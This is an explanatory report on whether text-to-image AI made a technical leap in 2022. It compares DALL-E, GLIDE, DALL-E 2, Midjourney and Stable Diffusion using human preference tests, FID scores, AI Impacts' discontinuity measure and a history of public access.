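# Did AI art jump in 2022? Public reaction compared with measured progress

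## The image generators of 2021–2022 and what counts as a jump

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Researchers have built such systems since 2015, but most people first encountered them in 2022, when several appeared within a few months. On August 10 of that year, Kirn (2022) told readers of a music-technology site, in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, that they had "almost certainly already seen a torrent" of generated pictures.

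The public reaction was abrupt, but the technology may not have changed as abruptly. Image quality kept improving in 2021 and 2022, while public interest rose, fell and rose again. OpenAI showed pictures from its first generator, DALL-E, on January 5, 2021, more than nineteen months before the public release of Stable Diffusion. The software developer Simon Willison (2021) called the examples "astonishing": a prompt for a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog had produced exactly that. In December 2021 OpenAI described GLIDE, a clear improvement. *From paintbrush to pixel* (Maerten and Soydaner, 2024), a review of the neural networks behind AI art, says GLIDE "did not garner the same attention" as DALL-E. Attention returned with DALL-E 2 in 2022.

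### Two ways to turn words into pictures

The first DALL-E works much like a language model, which writes by predicting one token after another. A token is any symbol from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) gives the example of a letter, which is a token from an alphabet of 26.

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) trained a network to compress an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. They then trained a second, much larger network on 250 million captioned images from the internet. Given a caption, this network predicts the 1,024 image tokens in sequence, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The compression sometimes blurs or erases the texture of fur, thin lines and small lettering.

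The DALL-E images OpenAI displayed in January 2021 were also a selection. DALL-E made 512 candidates for each caption, a second model called CLIP scored how well each one matched the caption, and the interactive examples on OpenAI's website came from the top 32.

To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image and add a little random noise to it repeatedly until only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise at each stage. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes some, and repeats. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) used 150 of these steps to make a small version of each sample picture, then a second diffusion model to enlarge it. Each step revises the whole picture, whereas DALL-E fills in its grid piece by piece.

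The prompt steers the process. At each step GLIDE makes one noise prediction with the caption and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no caption}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{caption}} - \epsilon_{\text{no caption}})$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives back the ordinary prediction with the caption. Larger values tend to yield more realistic pictures that follow the prompt more closely, at the cost of variety. (The setting also affects quality scores, which makes those scores harder to read.)

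Later systems use variations of this method. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2, in which one model converts the caption into the kind of numerical summary that CLIP computes for images, and a diffusion model generates a picture from that summary. Stable Diffusion greatly reduces the computing needed by removing noise from a compressed version of the image instead of from its pixels.

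Token-based and diffusion image generators shared techniques and overlapped in time, so the move from one to the other is hard to equate with the jump itself. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces part of the success of diffusion models to an earlier method for compressing images into discrete codes, and OpenAI compressed images for the first DALL-E in a similar way. Google presented a diffusion model, Imagen, in 2022, and about a month later it presented Parti, which used the older sequential approach and scored about as well.

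The systems that matter here, by the date on which their makers announced them or the public took them up:

- **January 5, 2021:** DALL-E, OpenAI's sequential generator.
- **January 5, 2021:** CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s newest AI models draw and recognize objects more efficiently* (2021) covered alongside DALL-E.
- **December 2021:** GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion-based successor to DALL-E.
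- **April 2022:** DALL-E 2, which combines diffusion with CLIP.
- **May 2022:** Imagen, Google's diffusion model.
- **Mid-2022:** DALL-E mini, a small imitation of DALL-E from outside OpenAI, later renamed Craiyon; crowds flocked to its public demo, as Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* recalls.
- **Mid-2022:** Midjourney, a diffusion model whose makers have not published its design.
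- **August 22, 2022:** Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released whole, for anyone to download, as Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed.

An announcement gives only the latest date by which an ability existed. OpenAI's researchers had GLIDE working for some time before they described it, and outsiders cannot tell for how long. Anyone charting the best existing system, meaning the strongest at a given date whether released or not, therefore has incomplete information.

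### How large a jump has to be

"Jump" needs a definition that does not depend on how surprised people felt. One comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden advances in order to judge how likely they are in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend would lead one to expect, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived:

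$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. At that rate, the record would be 610 today. A new machine reaches 800, which is 190 units above the trend. That much progress would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large", so this one is substantial but slightly too small to be large.

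The ten-year threshold is high, especially in fields that already move fast, where ten years of progress is a great deal. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped to start the boom in deep learning, does not meet it, because its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the contest's two preceding years. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one substantial discontinuity, but the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain them. An image generator that arrived three years ahead of trend would not meet the threshold, though it could still startle the people who tried it.

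The short history of text-to-image generation also makes it hard to say what the trend was before 2022. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues date modern work on the problem to 2015, only about seven years earlier. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points to calculate the size of a jump, and it uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend.

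The answer also depends on what one counts. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists the amount of cotton a machine could clean under perfect laboratory conditions, the amount users actually cleaned in a day, and the number of gins in existence. These are all reasonable measures, but they need not move together. Image generators have similar measures: the quality of the best existing system, the quality of the best system available to an ordinary person, and the number of people making pictures. A jump in users is real, but it is weak evidence that the best existing system suddenly improved. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same point about operating systems. The number of people using a new version jumps on launch day, but natural measures of how well operating systems perform may not change.

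Under this method, if progress stalls and then returns to the old trend all at once, the size of the discontinuity is zero, which matters for delayed releases. For example, if the trend is 2 units a year, five years without progress followed by a gain of 10 units gives 10 ÷ 2 − 5 = 0. The series would show a flat line and then a step, so a change can look sudden without counting as a discontinuity.

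### How researchers score pictures

All of this presupposes a number for picture quality, and the papers of 2021 and 2022 rely mainly on two.

A preference rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which human judges choose one system's image over another's. Nichol and colleagues showed judges two images and asked which looked more like a photograph or, in separate comparisons, which better fitted a caption. They collected 1,000 comparisons per question for each pair of systems. A judge who saw no real difference could call a tie, which counted as half a win for each system. If judges pick system A 600 times, pick system B 200 times and call 200 ties, A's preference rate is 70%. A rate of 50% means the judges favored neither system.

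Preference rates come close to measuring what matters to the public, but it is hard to build a trend from them because they show how often one picture is preferred to another, not by how much. A slight but obvious improvement and an enormous one can both score near 100%. The AI Impacts formula can't be applied without a common scale for all the systems.

The voting rules also differ. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues counted the winner of a best-of-five vote, which widens a lead. If each of five judges independently favors A 70% of the time, the majority favors A about 84% of the time. Readers therefore cannot directly compare figures from different papers.

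The other measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is calculated automatically. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to score how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A computer passes both sets through Inception, a network trained to recognize objects, and compares the average and spread of the network's internal values. A lower score means a closer resemblance, so if two generators score 30 and 10 against the same photographs, the second one's images are, as a set, more like the photographs. Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by adding blur, noise, swirls and black rectangles to real images, and the score rose as the damage increased.

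FID scores every system on one scale, so it can show a trend if everyone uses the same real images. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) cautions that scores from different collections are not comparable. Text-to-image work usually uses MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. That choice matters for a debate about art because a good oil painting does not look much like an everyday photograph.

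More seriously, FID compares sets of images without considering the prompts. A generator that drew good cats when asked for dogs, and good dogs when asked for cats, could score very well. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes a replacement largely for this reason.

FID can also differ from human judgments. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One* (2026) cites work by Stein and colleagues in which FID underrated diffusion models on pictures of faces. If the same bias holds for captioned scenes, FID would understate the progress from DALL-E to GLIDE. Maerten and Soydaner cite a 2023 result by Kirstain and colleagues that, for images made from prompts, better FID scores went with lower human preference.

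The guidance scale that gives a system its best FID can differ from the one people prefer. Nichol and colleagues reported GLIDE's FID at a scale of 1.5, which gave the best score. When they asked people to compare methods of guidance, they used a scale of 3.0, which they had tuned for human judges. Human judgments are the better guide to how the pictures would strike the public.

### Three explanations for 2022

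The most literal reading of the public reaction is that it followed a **capability shock**, a sudden rise in what the best existing systems could do. On this account, people were startled in 2022 because laboratories had just made a large advance, perhaps by switching to diffusion. If so, a chart of the best existing system's performance over time, including unreleased systems, should bend sharply upward shortly before the public reaction.

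A **visibility shock** is a sudden rise in what the public can see or use, whether or not the best existing systems have just improved. Laboratories may have advanced steadily while most people had no way to follow, so the public saw the accumulated progress all at once when access opened. If this explanation is right, the best existing system should improve fairly smoothly, the best system available to the public should improve suddenly, and excitement should follow release dates more closely than the dates of technical advances.

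The remaining candidate explanation is a **quality threshold**, a level of quality at which a tool becomes useful or entertaining to many people, so that a small improvement brings a large change in use. AI Impacts compares this to boats that gradually get better until they can reach the next island. On this view, earlier generators drew less interest because their pictures were not yet good enough to be worth the trouble. This explanation does not require a sudden technical advance or restricted access. A tool below the threshold should attract few people even if anyone can use it.

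AI Impacts also raises a general objection to thresholds. If developers know that a certain level of performance will be very valuable, they will spend heavily to reach it early, and the extra cost will offset much of the sudden gain. The group calls this argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that developers can foresee the threshold, which is difficult when the payoff is that people find a picture funny.

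More than one of these explanations can be true. A real leap in ability could take a tool past a threshold in the same month that a company opened access to it. The explanations are easiest to tell apart where ability, access and excitement changed at different times.

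## What measurements show from DALL-E to DALL-E 2

OpenAI compared DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 with one another, so its tests should show any leap in ability in the spring of 2022. GLIDE is the most important comparison because OpenAI described it in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2, but withheld the full version out of concern about misuse. If GLIDE's images were already about as good as DALL-E 2's, then most of the improvement in the best existing systems happened before the public saw any of it.

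### Side-by-side judgments

The first DALL-E also clearly outperformed one of the best earlier systems, DF-GAN, in a comparison Ramesh and colleagues reported in the DALL-E paper of February 2021. DF-GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Both systems illustrated captions from MS-COCO, the collection of everyday photographs. A majority of five judges chose DALL-E's picture as more realistic 90% of the time and as a better match for the caption 93% of the time. Because a majority vote widens a lead, the judges could each have favored DALL-E for realism only about 75% of the time and still produced the 90% result.

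GLIDE then beat DALL-E by a wide margin. Nichol and colleagues reported that judges preferred GLIDE's pictures 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% of the time for matching the caption. The conditions favored DALL-E, because CLIP selected its picture from a set of candidates, while GLIDE's was a first attempt. The researchers also ran the comparison without CLIP's selection, and again with it but with GLIDE's finished pictures blurred by the compression step that removes fine detail from DALL-E's.

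| Conditions | GLIDE preferred for photorealism | GLIDE preferred for caption match |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP picks DALL-E's best candidate | 87% | 69% |
| CLIP picks DALL-E's best candidate, and GLIDE's pictures are blurry | 66% | 61% |

(These figures are for the DALL-E setting that gave GLIDE the harder contest. At the other setting they tried, GLIDE won by more in all three rows.)

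Blurring cut GLIDE's photorealism score from 87% to 66%, so sharpness accounted for much of what judges liked, but they still preferred GLIDE to DALL-E without it. OpenAI trained the two systems on the same data with roughly the same amount of computing, and GLIDE had fewer than half as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The improvement came from a better method and took less than a year. This step is reasonable evidence for a capability shock.

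Meta also moved past DALL-E. In March 2022, *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) described a Meta generator that still predicted tokens in sequence, as DALL-E did. Judges compared 500 pairs of pictures, with five judges for each question. The majority preferred Make-A-Scene to DALL-E for photorealism in 81% of cases and for caption match in 66%. The researchers used their own rebuilt version of DALL-E, a third of the original's size, so these results probably overstate Make-A-Scene's advantage.

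DALL-E 2 followed in April. On *DALL·E 2*, the web page introducing the system, OpenAI advertised that evaluators preferred it to the first DALL-E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for caption matching. GLIDE's figures against the first DALL-E were 87% and 69%. With 1,000 comparisons, chance can move a result near 87% by about two points either way, and a result near 69% by about three. The two tests may also have differed in their details. Both photorealism scores are also high enough to hide a real difference between the two systems.

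A direct comparison settles more. Ramesh and colleagues, in the DALL-E 2 paper, showed judges pictures from DALL-E 2 and GLIDE side by side, with 1,000 comparisons per question. They first tuned every model's settings with a program that predicts which of two pictures people will find more photorealistic. They also added a test of diversity, in which judges saw two grids of sixteen pictures, each grid made by one system from a single caption, and chose the more varied grid. They tested two versions of DALL-E 2, and the better one did as follows:

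| Question | DALL-E 2's win rate against GLIDE | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Which looks more photorealistic? | 48.9% | ± 3.1 points |
| Which matches the caption better? | 45.3% | ± 3.0 points |
| Which grid is more diverse? | 70.5% | ± 2.8 points |

Photorealism was a tie, within the margin of error. GLIDE was slightly better at matching captions. (The other version of DALL-E 2 did worse on all three questions, winning 47.1%, 41.1% and 62.6%.)

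A user would notice the gain in diversity. Someone who enters the same prompt several times wants different pictures, and GLIDE at high guidance tends to repeat the same camera angle, colors and sizes. When Ramesh and colleagues lowered GLIDE's guidance scale to 2.0 to restore some variety, it came very close to DALL-E 2 on photorealism and caption match but was still less diverse.

On these tests, most of the gain that OpenAI showed the public in April 2022 already existed at least four months earlier. DALL-E 2 produced more varied images but was slightly less accurate.

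This argument has a gap, because the DALL-E 2 that Ramesh and colleagues tested against GLIDE was a research version. They also trained a "production version" with a modified design, for longer, on a larger set of images filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. That version made the striking pictures at the front of their paper, and it may well have drawn better than the one they tested. If the advertised 88.8% and 71.7% describe the production version, its lead over DALL-E was still close to GLIDE's, but a test with scores so near the maximum could miss much of the difference between the two.

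### FID and the ten-year test

Researchers measure FID, where lower is better, in two ways. Some train a system on photographs and captions from MS-COCO and then test it on other photographs from the collection. Others test a system "zero-shot", which here means without training it on MS-COCO. The zero-shot test is harder and closer to how the public uses image generators.

The scores below come from Nichol et al., Ramesh et al. and Gafni et al., except those for Google's Parti, which Maerten and Soydaner report.

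| System | Date of paper | FID, trained on MS-COCO | FID, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | April 2019 | 32.64 | |
| DF-GAN | August 2020 | 21.42 | |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 9.33 | |
| DALL-E | February 2021 | | about 28 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | | 10.39 |
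| Parti | mid-2022 | 3.22 | 7.23 |

The scores of OpenAI's three systems fell from about 28 for DALL-E to 12.24 for GLIDE and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. GLIDE accounts for nearly 16 points of the fall and DALL-E 2 for fewer than 2, which is consistent with the human evaluations. Make-A-Scene falls between GLIDE and DALL-E 2 in both date and score. Parti improved on DALL-E 2 by more than 3 points within a few months.

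AI Impacts' ten-year test needs an earlier rate of progress for comparison. The zero-shot column can't supply one, because DALL-E is its first entry. The trained column can. From AttnGAN in November 2017 to XMC-GAN in January 2021, FID fell from 35.49 to 9.33 in about 3.17 years. On a logarithmic scale, which treats a fall from 30 to 15 as equal to a fall from 10 to 5, the rate is

$$\frac{\ln(35.49/9.33)}{3.17\ \text{years}} \approx 0.42\ \text{per year}$$

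In other words, the score fell by about a third each year. At that rate, the step from DALL-E to GLIDE is worth

$$\frac{\ln(28/12.24)}{0.42\ \text{per year}} \approx 2.0\ \text{years}$$

The step to GLIDE took ten months, so GLIDE arrived a little over one year early. That is fast progress, but far short of ten years. The same calculation gives about five months of progress in the four months from GLIDE to DALL-E 2, so by this measure DALL-E 2 was almost exactly on schedule when it startled people in April 2022.

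A linear scale would be a poor choice for FID. The score fell by about 8.3 points a year between AttnGAN and XMC-GAN. At that rate, it would reach zero in early 2022 and then become negative, which is impossible. A fall from 30 to 28 also counts the same on a linear scale as a fall from 4 to 2, though the second would halve the remaining distance to zero.

When AI Impacts examined AlexNet's error rate, which also can't fall below zero, it checked the raw rate, its logarithm and its inverse. These three scales give similar results for the step from DALL-E to GLIDE: 1.9 years on the linear scale, 2.0 on the logarithmic and 1.8 on the inverse.

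The agreement makes the result look firmer than it is. One problem is that the rate comes from systems trained on MS-COCO, while the step is between zero-shot scores. This matters because the ratio of zero-shot to trained scores varies between systems. It is 3.3 for LAFITE, 2.2 for Parti and 1.6 for Make-A-Scene. A constant ratio would cancel out on a logarithmic scale. Nobody knows the ratios for DALL-E and GLIDE. If DALL-E's were 3.3 and GLIDE's 1.6, the step would shrink to about two months of progress. If the ratios were reversed, it would grow to nearly four years. The two-year figure is therefore only an illustration, although even the higher estimate is well below ten years.

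The past trend is also uneven. FID barely moved between AttnGAN and DM-GAN, and most of the improvement came in the next 21 months. The step from DALL-E to GLIDE equals only 14 months of progress at the later rate, which looks almost ordinary, but 14 years at the earlier rate, which would pass the test. The later rate is the better guide because the slow stretch had ended well before DALL-E appeared, but the scores are too few and scattered to give a well-established trend.

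Finally, this test was close to impossible to pass. Gafni and colleagues compared one set of real MS-COCO photographs with another and got an FID of 2.47, which they treat as a loose practical limit. Even if GLIDE had matched that score, it would have been only about five years early on the logarithmic scale, short of the ten years required. (On the inverse scale, a score of about 3.3 would have been enough.) The failure to reach ten years is therefore weak evidence against a leap. DALL-E 2's result is stronger evidence against one, because the release that the public reacted to barely departs from the trend.

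The starting FID score of 28 is also partly due to the blur that DALL-E's compression causes. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real photographs and every system's pictures, DALL-E beat all the earlier systems they tested by about 6 points. Without the added blur, it trailed the best of them by up to 2 points. Some of the fall from 28 to 12.24 therefore reflects the same gain in sharpness that the human judges rewarded. People do care about sharpness, but a gain in sharpness alone can improve the score a lot without making the pictures better composed or more imaginative.

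### What the tests left out

These numbers mostly concern everyday photographs. A typical caption in the DALL-E 2 paper's tests describes a green vase of red roses on a table, while the paper showcases pictures with prompts such as "an espresso machine that makes coffee from human souls". A system could improve greatly at the second kind of prompt while its scores on the first kind hardly changed. DALL-E's results also depended heavily on the choice of test images. On a collection of bird photographs, its FID was nearly 40 points worse than the leading earlier system's.

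In one test closer to art, Ramesh and colleagues prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with captions of existing artworks to generate 512 new "artistic" captions. DALL-E 2 and GLIDE each made four pictures per caption. A program trained on a large set of rated images to predict human ratings of beauty then scored all 2,048 pictures from each system.

Stronger guidance raised the predicted beauty of both systems' pictures, and DALL-E 2's pictures did not lose variety as a result. This agrees with the diversity test. But it is limited evidence about art, because no person judged the pictures. A program trained on past ratings scored them, and it may not recognize what people found new or funny in 2022.

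The tests also did not measure a large increase in picture size. DALL-E and GLIDE made pictures 256 pixels wide, and DALL-E 2 made them 1,024 pixels wide. OpenAI advertised this as "4x greater resolution", but the height also quadrupled, so the pictures had sixteen times as many pixels. They went from little more than thumbnails to a size that can fill much of a screen. The FID comparison was done at 256 pixels, so it did not reflect this increase.

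FID and human judges ranked two versions of Make-A-Scene differently. The 256-pixel version had an FID of 7.55, while a 512-pixel version with some further training changes had a worse FID of 8.70. Yet judges preferred the larger pictures for image quality 62% of the time.

DALL-E 2 composes each picture at 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it in two stages, so the extra pixels added less content than you would expect from their number. Ramesh and colleagues found that complicated scenes, such as a photograph of Times Square, still lacked detail, and suspected that the small starting size was the cause.

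Ramesh and colleagues acknowledged that DALL-E 2 was worse than the older GLIDE at attribute binding, which means giving each object the properties specified in the prompt. When prompted for a red cube on top of a blue cube, DALL-E 2 mixed up the colors more often. It also rendered text poorly, producing garbled letters for a sign that was supposed to say "deep learning". The researchers suspected that the cause was the CLIP summary DALL-E 2 draws from, since it may record that a scene contains cubes, red and blue without recording which cube is which.

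This could explain part of GLIDE's lead on caption match. It also suggests that each release wasn't better at everything. Developers made progress on binding later. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) reports that ten leading models could often handle basic attributes and relations but still had trouble with logic and comparison.

### Later tests that include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

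OpenAI's tests covered only its own systems, but many people encountered image generation through Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Outside researchers later rated several of the 2022 systems together.

The earliest of these tests, reported in *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022), compared only DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Twenty students rated the systems' pictures on a five-point scale, giving 3,600 scores in all. DALL-E 2 did better at drawing the right number of objects (65.7% against 54.4%) and at faces (81.7% against 70.2%). The two were about equal at shapes, at roughly 57% each. Three narrow tasks can't rank the systems overall, but the results show no sign that Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was better than DALL-E 2, announced that April.

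*Appeal and quality assessment for AI-generated images*, by Göring, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues at the Technische Universität Ilmenau in Germany, compared five generators with real photographs. Twenty-five people rated 146 pictures for appeal and quality. Pictures from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney scored about as well as the real photographs, while those from GLIDE and Craiyon scored low. The study used 27 prompts and only 11 real photographs, so the comparison with photography is rough.

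Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AGIQA-3K*, ran the largest of these tests. Twenty-one graduate students rated 2,982 pictures from six systems, using one slider for quality and another for how well the picture matched the prompt. Based on the ratings, the researchers sorted the systems into three groups:

- **Bad:** AttnGAN and GLIDE.
- **Medium:** DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.
- **Good:** Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion.

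GLIDE ranked low in both studies but tied with DALL-E 2 in OpenAI's test, probably because outsiders had a different version of GLIDE. OpenAI released only a small model, with 300 million parameters instead of the main model's 3.5 billion, and removed pictures of people from its training data. In Nichol and colleagues' ratings, the full GLIDE outscored a model of that small size by enough to imply that it would win about 65% of comparisons for photorealism, even though both had trained on the full data. The outside studies are therefore a poor guide to the full model, though a fair one to the version people could download.

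Li and colleagues also checked how well automatic scores agreed with their raters. FID's rank correlation with human ratings of quality was 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means none. The best automatic score they tested reached 0.84. The test is partly unfair to FID because FID compares whole sets of pictures rather than single ones.

Unlike the MS-COCO captions, many of Li and colleagues' prompts named an artistic style. Raters gave the best scores to Baroque pictures, then to anime and realistic ones, and the worst to abstract and science-fiction ones. DALL-E 2's quality rating varied by up to 0.6 points between styles on the five-point scale. Midjourney's rating varied less, which suggests that a test built on everyday photographs would have understated its quality. But Li and colleagues submitted their study in June 2023, after several new versions of Midjourney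 had come out, so its place in the top group does not show how good it was in the summer of 2022.

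## Who could use which system, and when

2022 was a visibility shock only if the public could not use image generators while they were improving. The leading systems were closed to the public during that time, but from January 2021 people could use others to make pictures from prompts for free, though the results were rougher than the ones OpenAI was showing.

A laboratory could describe a system in a paper, show finished examples in a demo, let invited people type their own prompts, or open the system to everyone. The table gives the dates for these four levels of access up to the end of 2022.

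| System | Described or shown | Open to invited users | Open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 (demo), February 2021 (paper) | No | No |
| Big Sleep | No paper | Not needed | January 2021 |
| VQGAN-CLIP | 2022 (paper) | Not needed | April 2021 |
| GLIDE, full model | December 2021 (paper) | No | No |
| GLIDE, small filtered model | December 2021 (paper) | Not needed | December 2021 |
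| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 (demo and paper) | April 2022 | September 28, 2022 |
| Midjourney | No paper | By May 2022 | Mid-July 2022 |
| Imagen | May 2022 (paper) | Not at announcement | No |
| Parti | Mid-2022 (paper) | Not at announcement | No |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | August 2022 | August 22, 2022 |

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI announced DALL-E and CLIP on January 5, 2021, but released only CLIP. Visitors to its website could browse pictures DALL-E had already made, but they couldn't enter their own captions. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement why it was withholding DALL-E, but it said it planned to study such models' effects on jobs, the bias in their output and the longer-term ethical problems.

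In February OpenAI published the code for only DALL-E's image compressor, in a repository that Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of public software, dates to February 23. As OpenAI notes in the repository, the release leaves out the network that generates images from text, so nobody could use it to run DALL-E.

OpenAI released only the small GLIDE model in December 2021 and withheld the full one. Nichol and colleagues explained that the full model would make it much easier for unskilled people to produce convincing disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people). They also worried that its pictures would spread harmful biases.

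Besides pictures of people, the researchers removed some violent images and hate symbols from the several hundred million internet images they had collected to train the small model. They then tried to defeat the filtering with hostile prompts but never got a recognizable human. Bias was harder to remove, and a prompt for "toys for girls" still produced more pink toys and stuffed animals than one for "toys for boys". The small model could also still edit photographs by filling in an erased area, which the researchers thought needed more study.

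OpenAI also checked what people might do by combining the small model with other software. Katherine Crowson, an independent programmer, had already published a program that uses CLIP to steer a diffusion model. When OpenAI plugged the small GLIDE into it, the program produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful images, of about the same quality as those it made with a diffusion model that was already public. OpenAI was therefore judging the risk of its release against free tools that people already had.

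Outside researchers could not examine the full models. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *VQGAN-CLIP* that the creators of DALL-E and GLIDE refused to let them study either system, and complain that the only evidence for the models' existence or performance was the word of OpenAI employees.

The complaint also applies to the comparisons of DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2, since OpenAI ran those tests itself. Over a million people used DALL-E 2 in 2022, which left no reasonable doubt that OpenAI had a strong image generator. But those users couldn't confirm that the full GLIDE was about as good, because they never had access to it.

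### The free notebooks of 2021

CLIP can score pictures but cannot draw them. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a 2021 account of the new art scene, programmers and artists took only a day to work out how to steer an existing image generator with CLIP. Within a couple of weeks, Ryan Murdock released Big Sleep, which paired CLIP with a generator called BigGAN.

In April 2021 Murdock and Crowson both tried replacing BigGAN with VQGAN, a newer generator from researchers at Heidelberg University. VQGAN produced more coherent pictures. Crowson's version became the public one, and its users called the combination VQGAN+CLIP or VQGAN-CLIP.

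The program searches for a picture that CLIP will match to the prompt:

1. VQGAN turns a grid of numbers into a picture. At the start the numbers are random, unless the user supplies an image to begin from.
2. The program makes many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping and tilting it, shifting its colors and adding noise.
3. CLIP converts each copy and the prompt into numerical summaries, and the program measures the average distance between the copies and the prompt.
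4. The program calculates which small changes to the grid would reduce that distance, makes them, and returns to the first step with the new grid.

Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds for each picture in their paper. The altered copies are there because CLIP's verdict on any single image is erratic, and averaging over many copies steadies it. In each round the program tries to lower this quantity:

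$$\text{loss} = \text{distance from the prompt} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the numbers in the grid. The second term pulls them toward zero, which helps remove patches of stray texture, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it pulls.

VQGAN-CLIP needs no new training, because CLIP and VQGAN were both already trained and free to download. But it must run a new search for every picture, so users wait longer.

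Most users ran the program in a notebook, a web page containing code that the reader can edit and run. Google's Colab service runs notebooks on Google's computers and has a free tier, so users needed only a browser and a Google account.

How long a picture took depended on the graphics chip. Crowson and colleagues say the process takes less than three minutes in Colab, but their measurements don't support this for most free users. One picture took 188 seconds on a V100, a fast chip, and 935 seconds (more than 15 minutes) on a K80, which they describe as the largest chip that free users could easily get. The small GLIDE took 96 seconds on the same chip.

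Writing good prompts took practice. In August 2021 Max Woolf, who writes the blog minimaxir, published a simplified notebook that also worked better on phones, along with advice on using it. Users could combine several prompts and weight them. For example, "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali:3 | artstationHQ | green and white:-1" gives the Dalí forest three times the weight of the second prompt, which asks for the polish of pictures on the art site ArtStation. The negative weight on the third prompt pushes the picture away from green and white. ML Berkeley recalls that it took users several months to discover that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to a video game engine, made the results look much more realistic.

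People who didn't want to run code had other options. Twitter accounts made pictures from their followers' prompts, and a chatbot did the same for anyone who joined a public server on Discord, a group-chat service. Businesses, including Wombo, also built websites and apps on the method. Crowson and colleagues count more than a dozen such commercial services and say that people had used the method on them over 10 million times by 2022. They don't explain how they reached this total, which counts uses rather than people, but even a much smaller figure would show that people could use text-to-image generation before 2022.

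The public tools also improved during 2021. VQGAN-CLIP came out about three months after Big Sleep. In August, Crowson released a notebook that combined CLIP with a diffusion model, and minimaxir judged its pictures more realistic but less fantastical. The small version of GLIDE came out in December. The best system that an ordinary person could use was therefore improving well before DALL-E 2.

The quality of these tools is less clear. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures matched the twelve prompts used to make them. They compared VQGAN-CLIP with minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, and with the small GLIDE run in two ways.

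| System | Average rating for matching the prompt |
|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 |
| Small GLIDE, steered by CLIP | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| Small GLIDE, with the guidance method of the full model | 2.3 |

VQGAN-CLIP had the highest rating on eleven of the twelve prompts, even though the researchers used its first picture and picked the best of five from each of the other systems.

These results come from VQGAN-CLIP's makers, who also chose the prompts. Many of the prompts ask for a medium or an artist's style, such as "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh", which suits a program they built for art rather than realistic photographs. They also told raters to put how well an image matched its prompt above how good it looked, so the ratings are weak evidence of which images looked better. They conclude that VQGAN-CLIP outperforms DALL-E and GLIDE, but they tested only an imitation of DALL-E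 and a cut-down version of GLIDE.

The ratings support the claim that, for artistic prompts, VQGAN-CLIP, a free tool from April 2021, could compete with the model that OpenAI released eight months later. OpenAI's unreleased systems were probably much better than VQGAN-CLIP. A writer for ML Berkeley who was enthusiastic about the scene conceded that the CLIP-based pictures were less precise and of lower quality than the DALL-E examples, but liked them for being "weird, trippy, and abstract".

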